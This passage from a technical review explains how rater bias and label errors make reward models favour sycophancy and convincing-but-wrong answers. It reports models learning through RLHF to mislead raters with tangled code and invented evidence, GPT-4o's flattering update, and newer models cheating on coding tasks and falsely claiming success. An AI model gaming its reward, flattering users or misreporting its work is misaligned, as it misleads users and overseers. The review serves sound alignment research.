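Here e is the average difference between the real and fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all these probabilities lie between d and 1 − d. With e = 0.02 and d = 0.1, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a positive tilt is guaranteed if raters choose agreement 56% of the time on every mixed pair. With d = 0.01, the term is 2.02, and they must choose it more than 88% of the time. The guarantee is weak when some comparisons are very one-sided because log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%.

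### How often reward models favour agreement

The theorems assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. To see what happens in practice, Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt of three public reward models on factual questions, mostly from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first.

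The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer and similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

The reward models thus favoured correction on most prompts, and rater bias may not explain all the exceptions. The instructions could have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct. In one, the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue, and in one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer. Finally, a small reward model that couldn't tell true answers from false ones might favour agreement on about half the questions even if its training labels contained no bias.

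In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) dealt with this last problem by keeping only questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested nothing. They then added a wrong or a right suggestion to the user's message. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. When the paper came out in March 2026, four of the five reward models were near the top of the leaderboard for the public benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025). The fifth, DeBERTa, was much older.

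| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Sided with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led the leaderboard, and a wrong suggestion still misled it on 31% of questions that it otherwise got right.

These rates also reflect some instability. DeBERTa chose the right answer to all of its questions when the user suggested nothing, but only 60% of the time when the user suggested the right answer. Much of its 63% rate may therefore come from sensitivity to any added sentence. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always chose the right answer when the user suggested it, but failed to choose it in most cases when the user suggested another. This pattern is much clearer evidence of a preference for agreement. Adding an irrelevant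 sentence to the prompt would be a useful control.

### Random and targeted errors

Early experiments made label errors look fairly harmless because the errors were random. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a random share of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. This slightly overstates the models' robustness, since with 30% reversed they kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without crossing it, as the formula for a uniform flip probability implies.

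*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer methods. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones left accuracy on RewardBench at 80.4%, close to the result without added noise. Replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Random replacement is milder than reversing the same share of labels, because a random label is often right by chance.

Wu repeated the random reversals in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF and left the test labels unchanged. The experiment used two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion. Besides accuracy, Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones.

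| Labels reversed at random | Loss of accuracy (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu estimates that DeBERTa lost half of its margin when 16.3% of the labels were reversed, and that Gemma lost half at 32.6%. At 16.3%, DeBERTa's accuracy would have fallen by less than 2.5 points. These reversals were added to an unknown number of existing errors, perhaps 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels.

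The arithmetic of uniform flips roughly predicts a shrinking margin. A reward model that exactly matched the choice probabilities would lose half of its margin on a pair when 15% to 25% of labels were flipped. The lower figure applies to pairs on which 95% of raters agree. Gemma's margin held up to a higher flip rate, but that estimate falls between 30% and 50%, where Wu ran no tests, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If every margin shrinks by the same proportion, the answers stay in the same order, and the developer can compensate with more optimisation pressure.

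A change in which answer the model prefers is more serious. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels reversed disagreed with the clean model on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 5% of pairs changed from wrong to right while 6% changed from right to wrong. Two clean models with different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the reversed labels probably caused only part of the 11%.

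Wu then kept the share of reversed labels at 30% but reversed either the pairs with the widest margins, where one answer was clearly better, or the pairs with the narrowest margins. Errors on clear pairs left most of the signal intact and changed DeBERTa's preference on 23% of test pairs, compared with 20% for random errors. Errors on close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model and changed DeBERTa's preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%).

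This result is surprising because if a reward model learned each pair separately, errors on clear pairs would do the most harm by teaching a strong preference for a much worse answer. Real reward models learn features that many pairs share, and Wu argues that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what they learn. However, Wu doesn't say how the experiment measured the margins used to select the pairs, so the finding needs a replication. If the finding holds, raters are most likely to err where errors do the most harm, on pairs of answers that are close in quality. Neither version of the experiment tested the effect of a bias towards agreement, because the reversals depended only on the margin.

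### Checking the damage with best-of-N

Lower margins and changed preferences matter only if they lead to worse answers. To test whether they do, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first N, and the clean reward model, serving as the "gold" standard, scored that answer. When the clean model made the selection, the gold score rose by 0.335 over a random answer. This gain shrank as corruption increased and was close to zero with half of the labels reversed.

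The corrupted models' own scores rose with N in every condition, including the one with no useful signal in the labels, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement even when the selection is no better than chance.

The gold standard is a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels. It can detect damage from the added errors, but it shares any biases the original raters had. If those raters favoured answers that agreed with the user, the gold model would score such answers higher. The clean model's gain of 0.335 is also partly due to its being trained on the same labels as the gold model. Checking the selected answers against known facts, or having experts compare them, would measure quality better.

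### How a local error spreads

Wu's reward models also relied more on length, which is easy to detect, as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half reversed, the labels carried no information about quality, yet the rank correlation with length was 0.39.

When a reward model relies on simple cues, rater errors on one kind of prompt can affect its scores on others. In the earlier example of unbalanced data, raters chose the response that agreed in 75% of all comparisons but in only 30% of those about false claims. A reward model with a single weight for agreement would give it a bonus of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, on every prompt. If the weight were fitted only to the comparisons about false claims, it would be a penalty of 0.85. The reward model therefore favours responses that agree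 with false claims, even though most raters correctly rejected them.

A larger reward model can learn to score agreement differently in different contexts if the training data contain enough examples of each. It may still apply the average bonus for agreement to prompts of a kind that was rare in training.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows the problem more directly by adding the words "Yes, you are right." to a share of the answers in a training set, for example 40%. The phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of quality. The ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was generally less accurate on natural examples than the two alternatives tested, particularly when the phrase was common.

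*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for naturally occurring cues in the Skywork collection, a dataset used to train many public reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the labels favoured an answer 65.5% of the time when only that answer used a list or similar structure, and 54.4% of the time when only that answer contained jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on this collection. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The language model then rewrote each exaggerated answer as a plain one, so that both versions contained the same side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the exaggerated feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a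 positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on more than half of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data. Part of this amplification comes from turning scores into choices. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18, and raters with that bonus would still pick the plain version 46% of the time. A reward model gives the same scores every time, so if two versions differ only in jargon, the same bonus makes the version with jargon win every comparison. The weight on jargon may therefore be no larger than the labels justify, but it still affects best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring answer however small its lead.

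The reward models preferred the version with exaggerated flattery about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but they disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of individual pairs. Three AI judges from 2024 and 2025 chose that version about 75% to 85% of the time. If a developer had replaced human raters with these judges, the labels would have favored flattery much more strongly.

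These results are compatible with the stronger preference for agreement that Fein and colleagues measured, because the two tests differed. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the user expressed an opinion and the exaggerated answer praised or validated it. In Fein and colleagues' test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, which is closer to the case where agreement is an error.

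### What standard accuracy tests miss

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held back from training. If the same raters labelled those pairs, a reward model scores higher if it copies their biases. Suppose one answer in each pair agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the user, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. A reward model that always favours agreement matches 60% of these labels, while one that always favours the truth matches 40%.

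Large errors in the labels can go unnoticed. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

Statistical tests can detect smaller faults if the developer has a clean reward model for comparison. In Wu's experiment, such a test detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. Developers seldom have a clean model, and those with the clean labels to train one would not need the corrupted labels.

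A reward model can also rank test pairs accurately while relying on the wrong cue. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. One robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it toward the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but it also favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head. A robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, scratching an itch, the learned reward was 92.8% accurate, but the robot succeeded 1.3% of the time.

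Public benchmarks use more carefully chosen pairs, and some report results by category. *RightDiff* (2026) describes two of them. RewardBench gives separate accuracies for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench plants errors in answers and varies their polish to check whether a reward model's scores depend more on substance than on style. It therefore tests for the mistake an inexpert rater makes when a wrong answer looks better than a correct one.

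A breakdown by subject can still miss a bias that depends on what the user believes. On questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B could answer, it kept the right answer nearly always when the user suggested it, but at most 42% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one. If 80% of such questions in a test contained no suggestion, 15% a right one and 5% a wrong one, the model would score about 97% overall. Each subject would look equally good if it had the same mix of prompts.

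Fein and colleagues also found that reducing some biases barely changed benchmark accuracy. They edited the reward models' internal states to reduce biases about length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edit and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. This suggests the edit had few side effects, but it also means that a developer could not have found the biases from the benchmark score. The bias against uncertainty was large. When a correct answer began with an admission of doubt, accuracy on the questions used to measure this bias fell by an average of 22.6%.

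Benchmark scores can help in choosing a reward model, but they are a less dependable guide for training than for best-of-N sampling. In tests of 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* accuracy strongly predicted best-of-N performance. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model separately with two AI judges that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the language model kept improving under one judge and got much worse under the other. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than accuracy on prompts similar to those used in training.

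The developer can test for a bias towards agreement by running the crossed experiment on the reward model, scoring the same answers when the user states no position, a true one and a false one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends varying the user's position in this way and reporting agreement, correctness and calibration separately. To find errors caused by raters' lack of expertise, the developer can separate questions that an ordinary rater could check from those that need a specialist, and record whether the correct answer is also the better presented one.

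The average score gap for each type of prompt is worth reporting alongside accuracy, because two reward models can make the same number of mistakes but have very different score gaps. A test with about 100 pairs containing a false stance is enough to estimate accuracy on such pairs to within 10 percentage points, which would reveal a fall from nearly 100% to 42%.

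## What optimisation does with a biased reward

A reward model that scores agreement too highly does harm only when a developer uses its scores to train a language model or to choose between answers. The harm depends on how much the reward model favours agreement, how often the language model already agreed with mistaken users, and how strongly the developer optimises for the scores.

### Reweighting the starting model

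RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty divided by β. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no improvement. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained one. Apart from a constant, the gain from adding probability to an answer is r(x, y) − (1/β) log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. This gain must be the same for every answer, which gives

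π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each existing answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and it creates no new answers.

Shapira and colleagues use the formula to work out how training changes a behaviour. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The trained model's rate of agreement is the average of A × e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of A, gives their Theorem 1:

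change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers have a larger average weight than corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of corrections.

Suppose a model endorses the user's false belief about two medicines in 30% of its answers, and each such answer earns one more unit of reward than any correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e (2.72), which raises agreement to 54%. With β = 2 and the same reward model, training multiplies them by 7.39, which raises agreement to 76%.

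Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × tilt,

where p is the starting rate of agreement. With β = 0.1, the model in the example should agree about 2.1 percentage points more often, which is almost exactly what the full formula gives. Theorem 2 extends this to a whole set of prompts: if the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average, agreement rises for every sufficiently small β. The bias in raters' choices on mixed pairs, which produces the tilt, therefore also predicts the first effect of training.

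### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. Leaving ties aside, y wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). Theorem 3 then gives

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

If every agreeing answer about the medicines outranks every correction, the user receives a correction only when all N answers are corrections. With N = 4, that happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance of an agreeing answer reaches 76%, the same as with β = 2.

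Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If agreeing answers scored 0.01 higher instead of 1 higher, best-of-4 would still return an agreeing answer 76% of the time, whereas training with β = 2 would raise agreement by less than half a percentage point. Random label errors that shrink all the score gaps equally therefore weaken training at a fixed β but leave best-of-N unchanged. In practice, answers differ in other qualities that affect their scores, so such a small score advantage would rarely rank every agreeing answer above all the others.

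### Certain models and rare answers

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time, and it approaches zero as the model becomes certain. If 1% of the answers about the medicines agree with the user, the same one-unit advantage with β = 1 raises agreement to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the bias has almost no effect on a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

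That protection weakens under strong optimisation. With β = 5, the model that started at 1% ends at 60%, and best-of-64 sampling raises it to 47% if agreeing answers always outrank corrections. Under moderate optimisation, though, a bias towards agreement does most of its harm on questions the model can't reliably answer on its own.

A forecast based on the average tilt can also be wrong, because exponential weights favour rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose all agreeing answers earn 1 and most corrections earn 0, but 5% of corrections are clear and tactful enough to earn 3. The average tilt is then 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 in favour of agreement. The table compares this case with the original example and with the reverse case, in which all corrections earn 1 and 5% of agreeing answers earn 3. The model starts at 30% agreement in all three cases.

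| β | Every agreeing answer leads by 1 | A few outstanding corrections | A few outstanding agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 38% | 23% |
| 1 | 54% | 37% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 13% | 55% |

Agreement rises at first, but the few errors left uncorrected eventually make it fall. The same happens in best-of-N, where agreement is 67% with N = 4 and 10% with N = 64.

The last column is more worrying because strong training pushes agreement well above its starting level, even though the tilt is negative and light training reduces agreement. A developer who saw only the tilt and the effect of light training might conclude that the reward model is safe. Developers who plan to optimise hard should therefore read the highest-scoring answers as well as compare averages.

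### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the tilt predicts the direction in which optimisation changes sycophancy. They sorted their prompts by the sign of the measured tilt, sampled N ordinary answers to each prompt from a second language model, and kept the one the same reward model scored highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt.

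Part of this result is unsurprising, since the same reward model supplied the forecast and selected the answers. But the forecast was based on answers that a different model wrote when instructed to agree or to correct. If the tilt had reflected only the style of those answers, it would have predicted poorly what happened with ordinary ones.

They also compared the second model with a version trained further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The further-trained version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts. Overall sycophancy can rise even when only 30% to 40% of prompts have a positive tilt, because the size of each change matters as well as its direction. Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, and agreeing earns 1 more reward than not agreeing on 35% of prompts and 0.3 less on the rest. With β = 1, agreement rises by 24 percentage points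 in the first group and falls by 6 in the second, so the overall rate rises to about 34%.

The PPO comparison involves one pair of models and can't show that the tilt caused the difference. The formulas also treat each prompt separately and assume that training reaches the best solution. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of agreeing learned on some questions can spread to others.

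### Mistakes that raters can't catch

Theorem 1 holds for any behaviour, including writing wrong answers that look right. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, a quarter have an obvious bug and a quarter have a bug that raters miss. Raters reject only the programs with an obvious bug, and the reward is 1 for approved programs and 0 for rejected ones. The table shows the effect of training with β = 2.

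| Programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 64% |
| Hidden bug | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious bug | 25% | 4% |

The model has improved, but raters now approve 88% of its faulty programs, up from 50%. The overall approval rate has risen from 75% to 96%, which exaggerates the improvement. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. They argue that after training on human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. In many fields, later experiments would expose such mistakes, but a wrong conclusion that an advanced AI is safe could lead to its release before anyone found the error.

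Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran an early experiment with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training two small models that are now very old. Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark.

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

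The team used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about the passages, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena votes. In programming, the reward was a rule that counted a program as successful if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The team chose this rule because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

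| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

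Less effort doesn't explain the errors either. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Its faulty programs often passed all the students' tests, while the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made bugs harder to find by reading. On the reading task, it supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

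### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the reading experiment and found that it cut the passages short during training. According to a check with GPT-4o, this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran this training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

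They then repeated the version with Arena votes. This time they used Llama 3.1, had the language model write out its reasoning before each answer, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

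Wen and colleagues replied in the critics' post on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second defence is only partly convincing, because a hurried rater can still look up a quotation, as the raters in Wen and colleagues' study could, while a reward model without the passage cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

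The critique does not refute all of the evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll retrained models in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

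The reading results therefore mainly show what happens when the reward contains almost no information about truth. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The programming results are stronger, though the reward there was a stand-in for raters rather than a model trained on their labels.

Much newer models also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts. They note that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. These figures don't show that rater error caused the behaviour.

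### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in reward signals may have made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

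OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), saying the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and the use of newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it described as an early assessment, OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

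The explanation fits the theory well, because adding reward signals together also adds their tilts. Suppose corrections score 0.5 higher than agreeing answers under the main signal, while agreeing answers score 1 higher under the thumbs ratings. A mixture of 90% main signal and 10% thumbs has a tilt of −0.35, and a 60/40 mixture has a tilt of +0.1. With β = 2, a model that starts at 30% agreement would end at 18% under the first mixture and 34% under the second, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

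OpenAI also said that it had released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and gave more weight to the users' reactions. User reactions are unlikely to reveal a fault that users like, such as sycophancy.

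A later New York Times investigation, reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gave a firmer account of the cause, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the trial had preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. After the release, teams at the company concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

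Outsiders had to infer the training method. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggested that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings of single answers, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert also quoted the researcher John Schulman, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. The same person always does both with thumbs ratings, so the incident is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-coupled labelling, but it was not a controlled test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) called the episode an example of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited the feedback to gain superficial approval.

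In its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, so the April change may have been a new use of a familiar signal. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, and Ryan Lowe, a former employee quoted there, inferred from OpenAI's fuller account that it had used these ratings in training for the first time, which goes beyond the evidence.

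Other causes may have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive described the restored March version as too sycophantic as well, so the problem did not begin with the April update. Training the same model with and without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal added to the sycophancy, but by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of what it had changed.

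## Correcting for the error during training

Developers often can't collect preference labels again, but they can give doubtful labels less weight, estimate how likely each label is to be reversed, or adjust the reward itself. Labels alone don't show whether raters favored a response for agreeing, so all of these corrections need outside information or an assumption in its place.

### Giving doubtful labels less weight

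In the log-odds model, a rater's reliability κ multiplies the gap in quality. A developer with an estimate of κ for each comparison can put it into the loss for training the reward model:

L = −log σ(κ[r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)]).

When the two scores are equal, a label with κ = 0.1 moves them a tenth as much as a label with κ = 1.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjusted the Bradley-Terry model for how likely an annotator's choice is to match their true preference. They estimated this likelihood from the difficulty of the case, using a model's prediction or signals such as time spent. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, their preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

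This suits raters who guess, because a guess on a hard question is weak evidence of quality. But a weight that depends only on the prompt can't correct a bias on that prompt. Suppose 60% of raters wrongly prefer the answer that says two medicines are safe to take together, and the developer sets κ to 0.25. The best-fitting reward gap is then 0.405/0.25 = 1.62 in favour of the wrong answer, four times the gap without the correction. Under the formula, a majority preference among unreliable raters implies a large difference in quality. The correction can help here only if the reward model learns from other prompts to reward accuracy and generalises to this one.

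Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that weighting by difficulty also discards good labels, such as those from people who avoid a common fallacy. They use an AI judge to estimate D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

κ = logistic(k(θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the value of D at which κ equals one half, and k controls how sharply κ falls around that point. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a label with D = 0.3 gets κ = 0.88 and one with D = 0.8 gets κ = 0.05.

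Because D depends on which answer the rater chose, two labels on the same pair can have different weights, and a minority of the labels can have most of the total weight. If raters choose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, each correct label needs more than three times the weight of a biased label for the correct labels to have the majority. In the example, each has about 19 times the weight, which gives the correct labels 86% of the total. If the judge were less sure and gave D values of 0.45 and 0.55, the correct labels would have only 35% of the total, and the reward model would still learn the bias.

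Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They turned each question into a pair with one correct answer and one biased answer. They generated the preference labels rather than collecting them from people. The labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four, and the researchers also tried other ratios. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a small language model, Mistral 7B. The table shows how often Mistral 7B answered correctly on CogBias after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

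| Biased labels per correct label | Same κ for every label | κ from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the model trained with three biased labels per correct one scored 49.2% with the method and 9% to 10% without it, though the test had only 21 questions. As expected, lowering κ equally for all labels didn't help, because this rescales the rewards without changing their order.

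The AI judge for CogBias was another version of Mistral 7B, and on some biases it tended to pick the correct answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases where this happened, and reversed the judge's verdicts on them. Twenty examples are enough to catch a badly reversed judge, because one that is right on only 30% of pairs would get most of the 20 right about 2% of the time. A judge that is right on 45% of pairs would be missed about 25% of the time.

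After this step, the judge was right on 82.2% of validation pairs. On the 21 biases where its accuracy exceeded 85%, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. On the four biases where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

Besides an AI judge, the method therefore requires correct answers for tuning k and θ. To reverse the right verdicts, developers also need to know which bias each pair might involve. CogBias includes this information, which ordinary preference data lacks.

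Another way to estimate reliability is to use agreement among raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that estimates each annotator's reliability, infers the true labels, and adjusts training to the level of consensus. This should reduce the influence of careless raters, but it can't detect a misconception that all raters share.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human labels with the scores of a committee of reward models and found low or no agreement on more than 25% of the dataset. Some of these labels are probably mistakes. But if the reward models were trained on labels from raters who favoured responses that agreed with the user, the committee would also flag labels from people who rightly preferred a correction.

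### Estimating the chance of a flip

Xu and colleagues put the flip formula directly into the training loss:

L = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

Here p is the probability of the recorded label under the current language model. The method, FA-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which infers an answer's reward as (1/β) log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], a measure of how much more probable training has made the answer. The probability p is σ of the difference between the two answers' inferred rewards. When ε = 0, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

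A logistic regression, the flip model, estimates ε from the average and absolute difference of the two answers' length, predictability and inferred reward. Training alternates between updating the flip model and the language model. It starts with a warm-up for the flip model, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

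The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient weight, which sets how hard each label pushes the language model towards the recorded choice. The ordinary weight is 1 − p, and FA-DPO changes it to

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

If p = 0.8, the weight is 0.2 at ε = 0, about 0.14 at ε = 0.2, and zero at ε = 0.5, where the label carries no information. At ε = 0.8 it is −0.3, so training pushes towards the answer the rater rejected.

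FA-DPO also reduces the influence of labels to which the language model assigns a very low probability. If p = 0.01, the ordinary weight is 0.99, but with ε = 0.2 the FA-DPO weight is only 0.03. This prevents one mistaken label from undoing a well-founded preference. But if the model is confidently wrong, FA-DPO gives almost no weight to the labels that could correct it.

Corrections that assume one flip rate, ε, apply the same correction to every pair. The cDPO method subtracts ε from the ordinary weight. At p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2 the weight is zero, so training stops raising p once p reaches the expected share of correct labels, 1 − ε. The rDPO method instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which gives a weight of 0.53 in the same case. This larger weight on every label lets the correct labels offset the flipped ones on average. The developer has to supply ε for both methods.

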